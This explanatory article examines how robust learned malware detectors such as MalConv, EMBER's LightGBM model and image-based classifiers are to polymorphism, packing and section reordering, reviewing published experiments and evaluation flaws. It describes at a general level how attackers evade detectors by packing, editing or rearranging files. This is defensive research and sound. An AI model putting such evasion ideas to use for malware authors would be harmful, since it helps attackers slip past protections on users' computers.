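# How robust are learned malware detectors to polymorphism, packing and section reordering?

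## What does a detector see in a program file, and what do these changes alter?

Malware detection means telling harmful programs from harmless ones, ideally before they run. Antivirus products long relied on signatures, which are hand-written rules that each match one known piece of malware or a small family. Signatures take skilled work to write and rarely catch anything new. Researchers have therefore trained statistical models on labelled files since at least 2001, hoping the models would recognise malware nobody had catalogued. Several antivirus companies now sell such detectors.

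Malware writers try to evade detectors by altering their files without changing what the program does when it runs. They can produce many copies with different bytes (polymorphism), compress or encrypt the program (packing), or rearrange its parts within the file (section reordering). Whether a change affects a detector depends on which parts of the file the detector reads, so it helps to know how a Windows program is laid out.

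### The layout of a Windows program

Windows programs use the Portable Executable (PE) format, which covers both .exe files and DLLs, the shared libraries whose functions programs can use. A PE file starts with headers, followed by one or more sections. The first header is left over from MS-DOS, and its last field gives the position of the PE header. The PE header records the type of processor the program needs, the number of sections and the entry point, which is the address where execution starts. It also contains the data directory, a list of 16 entries that give the locations of structures Windows must find quickly. The section table comes next and lists the name, size and position of each section.

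A section is a named block of code or data. By convention, .text holds code, .data holds variables, .rdata holds constants and other read-only data, and .rsrc holds resources. These names are for people's convenience. Windows ignores them, so a section named FOOBAR works as well as one named .text, according to a 2002 guide to the format in MSDN Magazine. The datasets behind *Echelon* (2021), a paper on reducing false alarms, contained more than 2,500 distinct section names, and files varied in which sections they had and in the sections' size and order. *Enhancing Malware Fingerprinting through Analysis of Evasive Techniques* (2025) drew on about 4.2 million reports from VirusTotal, a service that scans uploaded files with some 70 antivirus products. The files averaged around five sections and twelve resources, and most had three sections.

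Imports and resources matter a good deal to detectors. Imports are the functions a program uses from other files, listed by library. When the program starts, Windows looks up each function's address and writes it into a table, which the program uses to call the function. An analyst can read the list for hints of what the program can do. Resources are items such as icons, bitmaps and dialog boxes. *An In-Depth Look into the Win32 Portable Executable File Format, Part 2* (Pietrek, 2002) compares them to files in a tree of folders.

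Windows finds nearly everything in a PE file by following pointers. The section table records where each section sits in the file and where it belongs in memory, and Windows uses it to copy each section to the right place. The two positions usually differ. In the Windows XP version of KERNEL32.DLL, a core system library, the .data section begins 478,208 bytes into the file but 483,328 bytes above the address where Windows loads the library. Many files also carry relocations, a list of the places where Windows must adjust an address if it loads the program somewhere other than the linker expected.

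### Reading a file and running it

Dynamic analysis means running a program in an isolated virtual machine and recording which files it creates, which system functions it calls and which network addresses it contacts. Static detectors use static analysis, which means examining the file on disk without running it.

Running a program reveals its behaviour more directly than examining its file, but *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* (Raff, Barker and colleagues, 2017) lists several drawbacks. Virtual machines use a lot of computing power, some malware detects that it is being observed and refrains from malicious activity, and the test machine may lack something the malware needs in order to act. A static detector avoids these problems, but it can use only what the file's maker left visible. It also can't be right about every possible program, because the general problem is undecidable,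 according to a 1987 result cited in *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018). Anderson and Roth still regard static detection as an important layer of protection because it can stop malware before it runs.

### Three kinds of static detector

A feature-based detector classifies programs using measurements that experts have chosen. The standard example is the EMBER LightGBM model, which Anderson and Roth released with a dataset drawn from 1.1 million files. LightGBM builds gradient-boosted decision trees, a long series of small trees of yes-or-no questions in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The model's input for each program is a row of 2,351 numbers. Some come from parsing the PE structure: header fields, imported and exported functions, and the name, size and entropy of each section. Others need no parsing, such as counts of each byte value and statistics on readable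 text. Programs import different numbers of functions, so the software sorts the function names into 1,024 fixed bins to keep the row the same length. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version of the feature set, which has 2,568 numbers and adds details of code-signing certificates and of parsing errors in malformed files.

Entropy needs a definition, because it comes up wherever packing does. It measures how evenly a stretch of data uses the 256 possible byte values:

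H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of bytes that have value i. A block made of one repeated byte has entropy 0, and a block in which all values are equally common has entropy 8. Ordinary programs fall in between. In the dataset of *Bytes to Threats* (2026), benign files cluster around 5.8 to 6.3. Good compression and good encryption both produce bytes that look random, which pushes entropy towards 8, and a common rule of thumb treats a section above 7 as probably packed.

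A raw-byte detector is a neural network that takes the bytes of a file in order, rather than a list of features chosen by experts. The standard example is MalConv, a convolutional network introduced by Raff and colleagues, which can take in more than two million bytes. One advantage of this approach is that nobody has to write a parser for files that break the format's rules. Newer raw-byte detectors, including the one in *Bytes to Threats*, use transformers, the type of network behind large language models.

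An image-based detector is also a neural network, but it receives the bytes as a greyscale picture, laid out row by row with one byte to a pixel. Software then shrinks the picture to a standard size. The detector in *ViPER* (Qaiser, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) takes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 in all, so a program of one million bytes keeps roughly one pixel for every 20 bytes. *Echelon* raises the more basic objection that a byte with the value 80 gives the same shade of grey wherever it sits, although it can be a processor instruction in the code section and is the letter P in a text string. Raw-byte networks start with the same ambiguity, but they can learn from the exact neighbouring bytes.

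### What each change alters

Copies of polymorphic malware differ in their bytes but do the same thing. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (Raff and Nicholas, 2020) describes the usual result, in which one variant circulates in several versions with different hashes and substantially identical functionality. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the whole file. Changing a single byte changes the hash, so a blocklist of known hashes misses every new copy. A learned detector should in theory do better, because the EMBER features barely change when only a few bytes differ, though many of them change at once when the copies differ throughout their code. The word "polymorphic" covers both cases, so a claim of robustness to polymorphism means little unless the reader knows how much the copies in the test differed.

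Packing changes more of the file. A packer compresses or encrypts a program and adds a small routine to restore it when it runs. On disk, a block of random-looking bytes replaces the original instructions, text strings and much of the import list. When someone opens the file, Windows starts the routine, which rebuilds the original program in memory and passes execution to it. The program's behaviour stays the same, apart from this extra work at the start. A static detector can no longer read most of the content it would use, although packers can leave traces of the original file that matter for classifiers.

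Gibert, Totosis and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Packing on Machine Learning-Based Malware Detection and Classification*, tested examples of three types of packer:

- Compressors make the file smaller. UPX, which is free and very widely used, belongs to this group.
- Encrypting packers, or crypters, scramble the program under a key and decrypt it at run time. Hyperion is one.
- Protectors such as Themida and Enigma are commercial products for software companies that want to prevent copying and reverse engineering. They combine encryption with other defences, including code virtualisation, which replaces ordinary processor instructions with a private instruction set and an interpreter for it.

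Packers also differ in how they give the program back. Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues (2020), in *When Malware is Packin' Heat*, use a scale of six types, which they credit to Ugarte and colleagues:

- Type I runs a single restoring routine and then jumps to the original program. UPX is the best-known case.
- Type II runs a chain of routines one after another, and the original code is complete at the end of the chain.
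- Type III has routines that loop back to earlier ones, but there is still a clear handover from the packer to the program.
- Type IV mixes the restoring code with the program's own code, though the entire program is in memory at some moment.
- Type V restores the program one portion at a time.
- Type VI restores a single fragment at a time, sometimes just one instruction.

The scale matters much less to a static detector than to someone trying to recover the original program by running the file, since even a simple type I packer can hide the program's whole body on disk. With type IV, one well-timed memory snapshot captures the whole program, but with types V and VI the whole program is never in memory at once.

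Section reordering is the mildest of the three changes. It moves blocks of the file and corrects the pointers to them. Raff and colleagues note that the contents of a PE file can go in almost any order, because the headers record where everything is, and that functions inside the code section can also be reordered if the addresses that refer to them are updated. Every instruction and string is still in the file and readable.

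Reordering sections affects the input to the three kinds of detector differently. A count of byte values stays almost the same, because the only bytes that change are the corrected pointers. EMBER's section measurements are tied to section names, so order has little effect on them either. A raw-byte detector receives the same long runs of bytes at different positions. In an image of the file, whole bands of texture swap positions.

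In practice the changes overlap. Packing can modify, reorder and add sections, as *Novel Feature Extraction, Selection and Fusion for Effective Malware Family Classification* (2015) describes. It is also an easy way to produce polymorphism. When Aghakhani and colleagues wrote, VirusTotal was receiving more than 680,000 new samples a day, and some of them were old malware that had been packed differently.

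### Counting mistakes

The detection rate is the share of malicious files that a detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of benign files that it wrongly flags. Some papers, including that of Gibert and colleagues, report the true negative rate instead of the false positive rate. The true negative rate is one minus the false positive rate, so a true negative rate of 0.95 means a false positive rate of 5%.

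A learned detector gives each file a score, and its operator picks the threshold above which a file counts as malware. A higher threshold produces fewer false positives but misses more malware, so a detection rate means little without the matching false positive rate. Anderson and Roth's LightGBM model detected about 93% of malware at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and over 98% at a rate of 1%. MalConv, trained on the same files, detected 92.2% and 97.3% at those rates.

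Those figures come from a dataset that Anderson and Roth call relatively easy, because they counted a file as malicious only if more than 40 antivirus products already flagged it. Joyce and colleagues required just five unrelated products, and their LightGBM model detected 94.48% of malicious files at a false positive rate of 1%. This result doesn't show that detectors have got worse since 2018, because the newer test has different files, six file formats and a lower threshold for labelling a file as malware.

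Joyce and colleagues say that many detection tasks need a false positive rate below 0.1%. Suppose a detector has a false positive rate of 5% on harmless programs that have been through a packer. Given 100,000 such files, it raises 5,000 false alarms, whereas at 0.1% it would raise 100. If the same batch also contains 1,000 malicious files and the detector catches 95% of them, the person reading the alerts sees 950 real detections and 5,000 false ones. About five in every six alerts are wrong, and few people keep reading alerts like that for long.

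Family classification, unlike detection, starts with a file already known or assumed to be malicious and identifies its malware family. This helps analysts sort new files and trace where they came from, but it does not protect a computer, and success at it does not carry over to detection. Joyce and colleagues trained a LightGBM model to recognise 2,358 families, and it identified the correct one 67.97% of the time on a dataset where the same kind of model detects malware well. The distinction matters most for image-based methods, because researchers have mainly used greyscale images to sort malware into families, and a high accuracy figure from that work may come from a test with no benign files.

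### Packing is no proof of malice

Software companies also pack programs, to save space, protect intellectual property and stop people getting around licences, so a static detector can't assume that every packed file is malware. The counts below come from quite different collections. The oldest is by Rahbarinia and colleagues, who examined three million web downloads over seven months of 2014. Aghakhani and colleagues report that result next to their own.

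| Count | Files | Packed share of malware | Packed share of benign files | Chance that a packed file is malicious, if both classes are equally common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahbarinia and colleagues | Web downloads, 2014 | 58% | 54% | 52% |
| Aghakhani and colleagues | A security vendor's customers, 2015–2018 | about 75% | up to 50% | 60% |
| Gibert and colleagues | BODMAS dataset, 2019–2020 | 61.6% | 52.2% | 54% |
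| Qaiser and colleagues | 200,000 files, published 2026 | 76.2% | 73.1% | 51% |

The last column divides the packed share of malware by the sum of the packed shares of malware and benign files. This gives the chance that a packed file is malicious when the two kinds are equally common. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so knowing that a file is packed helps very little. On most computers, benign programs far outnumber malicious ones, so the chance would be much lower than the table shows. The vendor's 60% uses the highest benign share in the period, and Aghakhani and colleagues treat their counts as lower bounds. For BODMAS, a public research dataset, the paper reports 59.90% for malware, but its own counts (35,316 packed files out of 57,293) give 61.6%.

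These percentages are approximate, because deciding whether a file is packed is error-prone. Zhong, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Validation of Packer Identification Tools*, checked such tools by trying to unpack the files. On average, the tools recognised 63.6% of packed files as packed and named the right packer family 44.8% of the time. For one file packed with Themida, five tools gave three different wrong names and a sixth reported no packing. Entropy is also an unreliable sign of packing, because compressed archives and media files inside a harmless program raise it, and some malware, including the Zeus family, is designed to keep its entropy low.

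Errors of this sort mostly hide packing, but the definition of "packed" can make it look more common than it is. Qaiser and colleagues took their labels from Detect It Easy, a free identification tool, and counted installers as packed, which probably explains part of the very high packed share among their benign files. The count for benign files in BODMAS is also puzzling. Detect It Easy marked 40,243 of them as packed, but the ten most common packers and protectors that a second tool, PEiD, identified among them account for only 4,827. Joyce and colleagues instead took packer names from antivirus reports and found one for about 6% of the malware in EMBER2024, roughly a tenth of the share that Detect It Easy gives for BODMAS.

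## Who says learned detectors are robust, and against what kind of attacker?

The best-known claim that a learned classifier can cope with packing is from 2011 and concerns malware converted to images. Later papers report accuracies of 98% or more on packed files. Many of these results come from tests that included no benign programs or that measured something other than whether a file is malicious. Hardly any involve an attacker who reacts to the detector.

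### The image papers of 2011

*Malware Images*, a 2011 paper by Lakshmanan Nataraj and three co-authors, introduced turning malware into greyscale pictures and sorting them by family. It reports 98% accuracy on 9,458 files from 25 families, and its abstract mentions "interesting resilience to popular obfuscation techniques such as section encryption". Every file was malware, so the 98% measures family classification, not detection.

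As Nataraj explains in the slides for *Malware Images*, the classifier reduces the texture of each file's picture to 320 numbers, finds the known files with the most similar numbers and picks the family that most of them belong to. To test packing, the researchers ran unpacked malware from 11 families through three packers. They counted each packed version of a family as a new family, which gave 44 in all. The classifier confused only versions of the same original family, and only where packing had compressed the files little.

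That result contradicts the common belief that a packer makes all its output look alike. But the classifier was trained on examples of every family in every kind of packing, so it never had to recognise a known family under a new packer. The same is true of a larger test in *A Signal Processing Approach To Malware Analysis* (Nataraj, 2015), which covered ten families and eight packers and reached 99.44% on 900 files. Each combination of family and packer had ten files, and each round of testing held back a tenth of the collection, so the training data typically included about nine other files from the same family and packer as the test file.

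Nataraj, Yegneswaran and colleagues (2011) went further in *A Comparative Assessment of Malware Classification*, writing that the picture method "seems resilient to contemporary packing strategies". On 393 files from six families, it named the right family 95% of the time, compared with 98% for dynamic analysis, but took 60 milliseconds per file instead of four minutes. Its accuracy was 97.6% on 3,131 files from 24 families. It fell to 72.8% on 63,002 files from 531 families, partly because the labels there treated close variants as separate families.

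The make-up of the 24-family set helps to explain why packing did so little harm. According to the packer identification tool PEiD, seven families consisted entirely of packed files and fifteen had no packed files. Four families each used a packer that no other family in the set used, so recognising the packer would have been enough to identify them. This can't be the whole explanation, since another four families all used UPX and the classifier still told them apart. Nataraj and colleagues say their claim holds only if the packers in the test also appear in training. They also concede that an attacker who knows the method could obfuscate malware to defeat it.

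They once tried to include benign programs. One of their collections had 7,622 files that earlier researchers had labelled benign, and the classifier confused this group more than any other. Microsoft's antivirus product flagged 3,393 of the files as malicious. The team dropped the group and reported 86.2% accuracy on the remaining malware.

### Claims since 2020

In *Image-Based malware classification using ensemble of CNN architectures (IMCEC)*, Vasan, Alazab and colleagues (2020) describe their task as detection. They combined several convolutional networks and report over 99% accuracy on unpacked malware and over 98% on packed malware, with few false alarms. Their abstract does not mention benign programs. In *The Road Less Traveled*, Brosolo, P and Conti (2025) trace the results to Malimg, the public version of the 2011 image collection, which contains only malware. If both figures come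 from Malimg, "accuracy" means how often the system named the right malware family, and a false alarm is a file assigned to the wrong family.

Brosolo and colleagues built a convolutional network that scored 98% on Malimg, then tested it on 15 malware families collected between 2015 and 2022. This test had no benign files either. They scored it with F1, which falls when the network misses members of a family or wrongly assigns files to it.

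| Test files | F1, original training | F1 after adding changed copies to training |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 87.8% | 87.7% |
| Code rewritten with equivalent instructions | 84.7% | 85.2% |
| Packed with UPX | 35.7% | 51.1% |

Brosolo and colleagues conclude that the network resists code rewriting well, which seems right for the simple rewriting they used, because swapping a few instructions barely alters a picture's texture. The 52-point drop under packing is harder to interpret. Only a quarter of the files could go through the packer, and four of the 15 families dropped out of the test, so the two scores come from different mixtures of malware. Still, the drop is too large to ignore, and it happened with one of the simplest packers in use. They also describe a 2024 system by Kumar and colleagues that is supposed to resist polymorphic code. It scored 99.36% on Malimg and 92.11% on real-world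 malware.

Alkhateeb, Ghorbani and Habibi Lashkari (2025), in *Packed Malware Detection Using Grayscale Binary-to-Image Representations*, claim "robust generalization" to unknown packers, and their data included packed benign software. However, their networks classify files by whether they are packed, so a packed game and a packed virus should both get the label "packed". An antivirus company can use that label to choose which files to unpack for further analysis, but not to identify the malware.

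*A Method for Packed (and Unpacked) Malware Detection* (2025) reports accuracy above 98% in most cases. It used one set of unpacked programs and three sets made with different packing methods. Three is a small number, given that Aghakhani and colleagues found traces of 48 packers in the files they collected from the wild.

Qaiser and colleagues also call their detector robust. Of the recent image tests, theirs used the most demanding set of benign files, most of which were packed. The detector caught 83.8% of the malware while flagging 13.4% of the benign files. With the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, it caught 46.4% of the malware.

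Their network also estimates whether each file is packed and adjusts its malware score accordingly, but this seems to add very little. They measure performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a random malicious file gets a higher score than a random benign one. AUC was 0.9244 without any training on packing and 0.9260 with the full design. A separate training run of the full design scored 0.9280, so chance differences between runs are about as large as the gain. Qaiser and colleagues also split their files at random and report a single score for packed and unpacked files together. Their test comes closest to what a computer's owner wants to know and has the lowest accuracy of the group.

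### What the attacker knows

Security researchers describe an attacker by goal, knowledge and abilities. The goal here is to get malware past the detector. A claim of robustness could refer to any of four situations, in rising order of difficulty for the defender:

- New samples met in the wild. Nobody is aiming at this particular detector, and the test is whether it recognises malware that appeared after its training data. A random split of one collection is easier, because close relatives of the test files end up in training.
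- Blind changes. A malware writer packs or edits files without regard to any particular detector, hoping that some copies get past whatever the victims have installed.
- An adaptive attacker with query access. This attacker can submit files to the detector, look at the verdicts or scores, and keep changing the malware until a version passes. Someone who owns a copy of an antivirus product can do this in private.
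- An adaptive attacker with full knowledge. This attacker has the model itself and can calculate which parts of the file affect its score most.

An adaptive attacker can do everything a blind one can, so a detector that withstood every adaptive attack would also withstand blind use of the same changes. Good results against blind changes don't show that a detector would withstand adaptive attacks. The image papers mostly run an easier test than any of the four, because random splits put near-copies of the test files in the training data. Raff and colleagues argue that MalConv can pick up a telling pattern anywhere in a file, but this argument concerns moving sections, which is a blind change.

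In all four situations the program must still work. An attacker could fool any static detector by overwriting the whole file with zeros, but the result would harm nobody. A single wrong byte can stop a program from running, whereas someone can alter every pixel of a photograph slightly without a viewer noticing. Experiments should therefore check that the changed files still behave as before, which takes work. Aghakhani and colleagues ran their packed files, compared them with the originals and found the original behaviour in 94.56% of cases. Without such a check, a study may count broken malware as successful evasion and make the detector look weaker than it is.

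### Learned models against antivirus products

The best evidence in favour of learned detectors comes from Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge*. They measured each detector's accuracy on files known to be malicious or benign, then changed the files and measured again. They use the drop in accuracy as their measure of robustness. Comparing antivirus products on raw accuracy can mislead, because every company trains on its own secret data, which may include the test files. This design avoids that problem.

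Fleshman and colleagues tested two learned models, MalConv and an n-gram model that checks a file for a million short sequences of bytes. Both learned from about two million files, and the test set had about 80,000 more, split almost evenly between malicious and benign. They compared the models with four commercial antivirus products, which they do not name because the licences forbid published comparisons. They chose products that were not advertised as mainly based on machine learning, and turned off any cloud features that might upload files.

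The attacker in these experiments knew nothing about the detectors' algorithms, features or training data. Fleshman and colleagues call this the best case for the defender, and justify the choice by arguing that real attackers already succeed under the same restrictions.

The first experiment applied small random edits to 1,000 malicious files, such as renaming sections or adding unused imports. None of the edits should change what the program does. Each file received up to ten cumulative edits, and every detector scanned it after each one. Only 3 files evaded the n-gram model and 20 evaded MalConv, while between 130 and 783 evaded each antivirus product. Nearly all the files that evaded the learned models had scores close to the detection threshold before any edits. Evasion stopped rising after the third edit for the n-gram model and the fourth for MalConv, but kept rising for the antivirus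 products.

The second experiment overwrote up to 2,048 consecutive bytes in each of 40,000 malicious files, on average less than 0.5% of the file. In the hardest version for the learned models, the new bytes came from benign programs in their own training data. The attacker could query the n-gram model to find a promising place to overwrite, so this test goes slightly beyond blind changes. Only 0.13% of the files evaded the n-gram model, and MalConv was almost as robust. Accuracy fell for all four antivirus products. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the learned models use evidence from across the file, whereas a signature may depend on one small piece. They acknowledge that some of the overwritten files may no longer have worked as malware.

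Packing gave a more mixed result. Fleshman and colleagues packed both the malicious and the benign test files with UPX:

| Detector | Malware flagged before packing | Malware flagged after packing | Benign files flagged before packing | Benign files flagged after packing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-gram model | 98.7% | 95.0% | 7.9% | 25.2% |
| MalConv | 97.2% | 92.2% | 9.3% | 31.9% |
| Antivirus 1 | 99.5% | 60.8% | 5.7% | 3.0% |
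| Antivirus 2 | 64.9% | 56.5% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Antivirus 3 | 80.5% | 57.6% | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| Antivirus 4 | 91.9% | 95.2% | 6.2% | 6.6% |

Packing had little effect on how much malware the learned models detected, but it increased their false alarms. MalConv flagged almost a third of harmless programs once they were packed, probably because most of the packed files in its training data were malicious. Three of the four antivirus products missed far more malware when it was packed, but their false alarms hardly changed. The fourth did slightly better than before, which suggests that it can unpack UPX files.

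The last experiment inserted malicious code into 13,560 benign programs using a method that reuses instructions already in each program. The share of files flagged rose by only 0.4 percentage points for the n-gram model and 1.2 points for MalConv. It rose by 22.1 points for one antivirus product, and Fleshman and colleagues suspect that its makers had prepared for this method. The altered programs did contain detectable traces, since a new n-gram model trained specifically to spot them was right 97.6% of the time. The original models had too few examples of the method in their training data.

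Fleshman and colleagues caution that learned detectors "may be slower to adapt in the face of significantly novel attacks". Analysts can write a signature as soon as they understand a new trick, but training a model to detect it requires enough real examples, or artificial ones. They doubt that artificial examples of one trick would help much with the next. They also point out that once a model has trained on a particular change, testing it on that change is no longer a fair test of generalisation.

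The favourable results apply only to detectors that read bytes, not to learned detectors in general. Anderson, Filar and Roth had earlier tried the same kind of small edits on a model that used header fields and other chosen features, and 13% of the malware evaded it with edits picked at random. The n-gram model and MalConv were also tested at thresholds that gave false positive rates of 7.9% and 9.3%, many times what a company could accept in a product. The files that evaded detection were those that scored close to the threshold, and a stricter threshold would probably put more malware in that range. But the threshold can't explain the entire difference, because two of the antivirus products also had false positive rates around 6% and did much worse on the small edits.

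### Average accuracy and worst-case accuracy

Suppose a detector catches 95% of the variants that a polymorphic malware writer produces. Whether this is good news depends on how many variants the attacker can try. Let f be the detector, x a file and y its correct label, and let T be the set of changes that leave the program working. The expression 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false, and E stands for the average over files. Average accuracy is then

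E[average over t in T of 1(f(t(x)) = y)]

and worst-case accuracy is

E[min over t in T of 1(f(t(x)) = y)]

The minimum is 1 if the detector classifies every version of the file correctly, and 0 if it gets even one wrong.

If a detector catches each variant of a malicious program 95% of the time, independently of the others, its average accuracy is 95%, but its chance of catching all of a program's variants is lower. With ten variants per program, that chance is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. For the other 40% of programs, an attacker who can test the variants in advance will find at least one that passes. With a hundred variants per program, the detector would catch all of them for only 0.6% of programs.

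Real mistakes are not independent. If the detector misses every variant of the same 5% of programs, worst-case accuracy is 95%. If it misses at most one of each program's ten variants, half of all programs have a variant that gets through, and worst-case accuracy is 50%. Average accuracy over the changed files is 95% in both cases, as it is when mistakes are independent, so when a paper reports only that average, worst-case accuracy could be anywhere from 50% to 95%.

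The small-edits experiment by Fleshman and colleagues is better than an average in this respect, because a file counted as caught only if the detector was right after every edit. If each edited version had independently had a 5% chance of escaping, about 400 of the 1,000 files would have got past the n-gram model. Only 3 did, so the model's mistakes were evidently concentrated in a few borderline files. But the experiment covers at most ten versions of each file, with random edits of a few types. The detection rate against the most effective changes an attacker could make can only be lower, and measuring it requires an attacker who deliberately searches for those changes.

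### What earlier tests left out

Aghakhani and colleagues reviewed 30 papers on detecting or classifying malware with machine learning and static analysis, to see how each had dealt with packing:

| Treatment of packing | Papers |
|---|---|
| No mention of packing or obfuscation | 10 |
| Method works only on unpacked files | 10 |
| Claims to work whether or not files are packed, without discussing packing bias in the data | 7 |
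| Focuses on packed files | 3 |

The seven papers include the one that introduced MalConv. Some do not mention packed benign programs, and others look at packing briefly but run their full evaluation on unpacked files. The three papers that focus on packing used signature tools such as PEiD, which misses about 30% of packed files, to decide which files were packed. They also made their own packed benign files with only a few packers. If the malware in the same dataset was packed with other packers, a model could score well just by learning which packers go with which label.

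Leaving out packed benign software can bias the labels as well as the test. Aghakhani and colleagues took 613 programs from a fresh copy of Windows 10, packed them with Themida and sent them to VirusTotal. More than ten antivirus products flagged 564 of them as malicious. Researchers often use VirusTotal verdicts to label their training data, so harmless packed programs can enter a dataset as malware. A detector that learns to treat packing as malicious would then be scored as correct when it flags these mislabeled programs.

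The image papers have a further problem with their standard benchmark, Malimg, whose public version has 9,339 files. Gibert and colleagues examined the programs behind its pictures and found that simple structural traits, such as section names or a section that is identical in every member of a family, are enough to tell 14 of the 25 families apart without error. Three more are easy to distinguish as a group because only they have a relocation section, named .reloc. All the VB.AT samples share one section that is identical byte for byte. Other families can be recognized by the tools used to build their files. The packer UPX appears in 158 of the 159 Lolyda.AT samples and is almost absent elsewhere in the collection, and 135 of the 158 Rbot!gen samples use another packer, FSG.

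Gibert and colleagues chose these traits after looking at the labelled files, so their rules have not been tested on new malware, as a trained model should be. But their finding undercuts the usual reading of a high score on Malimg, because a network can name most of the families correctly by matching fixed pieces of the files, many of which a packer would alter. Researchers still use Malimg. *Malware Classification from Binary Images Using Machine Learning* (2026), a review of 69 studies, puts the best reported accuracy on it at 99.97%.

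The newer BODMAS collection has similar regularities. In one family, 909 of 920 samples contain the same section. Some identical sections also appear in several families, which Gibert and colleagues attribute to malware writers using the same packer or obfuscation tool. An image classifier trained on such files may have learned to recognise the tool instead of the malware inside.

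## Does moving sections around change the verdict?

Section reordering should be the easiest of the three changes for a detector to withstand, because it hides nothing. MalConv was designed with this kind of change in mind, and there is a good mathematical argument that section order barely affects its output. Image-based detectors have much less protection. However, this is the least tested of the three robustness claims, because hardly anyone has checked either point by reordering the sections of real programs.

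### How MalConv discards position

Raff and colleagues regard large-scale rearrangement as the most important spatial property of program files for a detector to handle. The only part of a PE file that they treat as fixed is the MS-DOS header at the start. MalConv deals with this in four steps:

1. The network replaces each byte with a list of eight numbers that it learned in training, called an embedding. Using the byte values themselves would imply that 80 is more like 81 than like 200, which is false for program code.
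2. It cuts the file into consecutive windows of 500 bytes and applies 128 filters to each window. A filter is a learned pattern, and its response is a number that is higher when the window matches the pattern better. The filters are gated, which means that each has a partner that reads the same window and produces a number between 0 and 1. The network multiplies the two.
3. For each filter, the network keeps the highest response from anywhere in the file and throws the rest away. This is global max-pooling. A file of two million bytes has 4,000 windows and so 512,000 responses, of which 128 survive.
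4. Ordinary fully connected layers turn the 128 numbers into a verdict.

The third step is the one that removes position. Write w₁, …, wₙ for the windows of a file and hⱼ(w) for the response of filter j to window w. The number that survives for filter j is

zⱼ = max over t of hⱼ(wₜ)

and the verdict depends only on z₁, …, z₁₂₈. Shuffling the windows changes which t gives the maximum but leaves the maximum alone.

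Suppose a file consists of three blocks, A, B and C, each exactly one window long, and the network has just two filters:

| Order of blocks | Responses of filter 1 | Responses of filter 2 | Numbers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.2, 0.9, 0.4 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.9 and 0.7 |
| C, A, B | 0.4, 0.2, 0.9 | 0.3, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.9 and 0.7 |
| B, C, A | 0.9, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 | 0.9 and 0.7 |

The other three orders give the same two numbers, so the verdict is the same for all six. The order of bytes inside a block still matters, because each filter reads its window from start to end.

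Taking an average would also ignore order, since the average of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4 is 0.5 in any arrangement. Raff and colleagues chose the maximum because many useful clues occur only once in a file, and an average over thousands of windows would barely reflect them. This matters most when someone has hidden a little malicious code in a large harmless program. Researchers at the antivirus company Avast later found that averaging worked better in their network, but they used only files of up to 512 KB.

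This argument rests on the model's design. Raff and colleagues did not reorder the sections of any files to see whether the verdicts held. Their closest evidence is a comparison of architectures. Accuracy fell when they passed the filter responses to a recurrent network, which processes its input in sequence. They attribute the drop to this arrangement requiring information to appear at regular positions. The result supports using max-pooling on ordinary files, but the comparison did not include files with reordered sections.

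### Why the invariance is only approximate

Real sections do not line up with MalConv's windows. For example, suppose each window holds four letters and a filter responds at 0.9 to the sequence KLMN. If the sequence moves by two letters, one window ends in KL and the next begins with MN. The filter might then respond at 0.3 and 0.4, so the number it passes on drops from 0.9 to 0.4 even though all four letters are still there.

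This kind of shift is likely in Windows programs because their sections normally start at multiples of a fixed number of bytes, called the file alignment. *On Deceiving Malware Classification with Section Injection* (Da Silva and Pamplona Segundo, 2023) found an alignment of 512 bytes in 7,475 of the 9,339 files in the Malimg collection, and 1,024 or 4,096 bytes in the rest. A section that starts at byte 1,024 begins 24 bytes into one of MalConv's 500-byte windows. If the same section starts at byte 5,120, it begins 120 bytes into a window, so the network divides all of its content at different points.

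Later versions of MalConv use windows of 512 bytes because several research groups had found that powers of two give better accuracy on program files. The change should also make the network less sensitive to section order. If every section starts at a multiple of 512, moving whole sections only shuffles the windows, as in the example with blocks A, B and C. The windows won't line up perfectly with the sections in all malware, since da Silva and Pamplona Segundo found samples whose sections break the alignment rule.

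Another complication is that reordering sections requires correcting pointers in the headers. These pointers take up few bytes, but MalConv relies heavily on the PE header. Raff and colleagues traced the winning windows in 224 files and found that 58% to 61% of them were there. The code itself needs no correction if the sections change order only on disk, but many addresses inside it have to change if the order in memory changes too.

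The original MalConv also read only about the first two million bytes of a file. For longer files, the order of the sections determined which ones the network read, and max-pooling can't find a pattern in a section the network hasn't read. About 14% of the files in the 2018 EMBER dataset are longer than 2 MB, and the largest is 271 MB. Many later studies set lower limits to save memory. Da Silva and Pamplona Segundo gave MalConv the first 1 MB, and a study by the security company FireEye used 100 KB.

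### The 2021 successor

*Classifying Sequences of Extreme Length with Constant Memory Applied to Malware Detection* (Raff, Fleshman and colleagues, 2021) removed the length limit. The limit existed because training the original network meant storing every filter's responses to every window, although max-pooling then discarded nearly all of them. The new method first scans the file in overlapping chunks and records only where each filter responds most strongly. It then joins the pieces at those locations into a short sequence and trains on that. Memory use fell from 128 GB to 1.1 GB, and the time for one pass through the training data fell from 21.5 hours to 70 minutes.

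Accuracy on the 2018 EMBER data was almost the same when the detector read whole files (91.1%) as it was with the old limit (91.3%). Reading whole files does make the detector more robust, because a section near the end of a large file now counts as much as one near the start.

The same paper addresses a weakness that comes from ignoring position. The original MalConv judges each window separately, so it can't learn that two clues far apart in a file are suspicious only in combination. Code for encryption is common in harmless programs, for example, but encryption together with access to the user's files may point to ransomware. The successor first computes a summary of the whole file, g, and uses it to turn individual windows up or down. If xₜ is the list of filter responses at window t, the network multiplies xₜ by

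σ(xₜᵀ tanh(Wᵀg))

where W is a learned table of numbers and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In one malicious file, the addresses of the attacker's servers were more than 6,000 bytes away from the names of the functions for connecting to the internet. Without the summary, none of the filters picked out those function names in the final step. With it, ten did. Accuracy rose to 93.3%.

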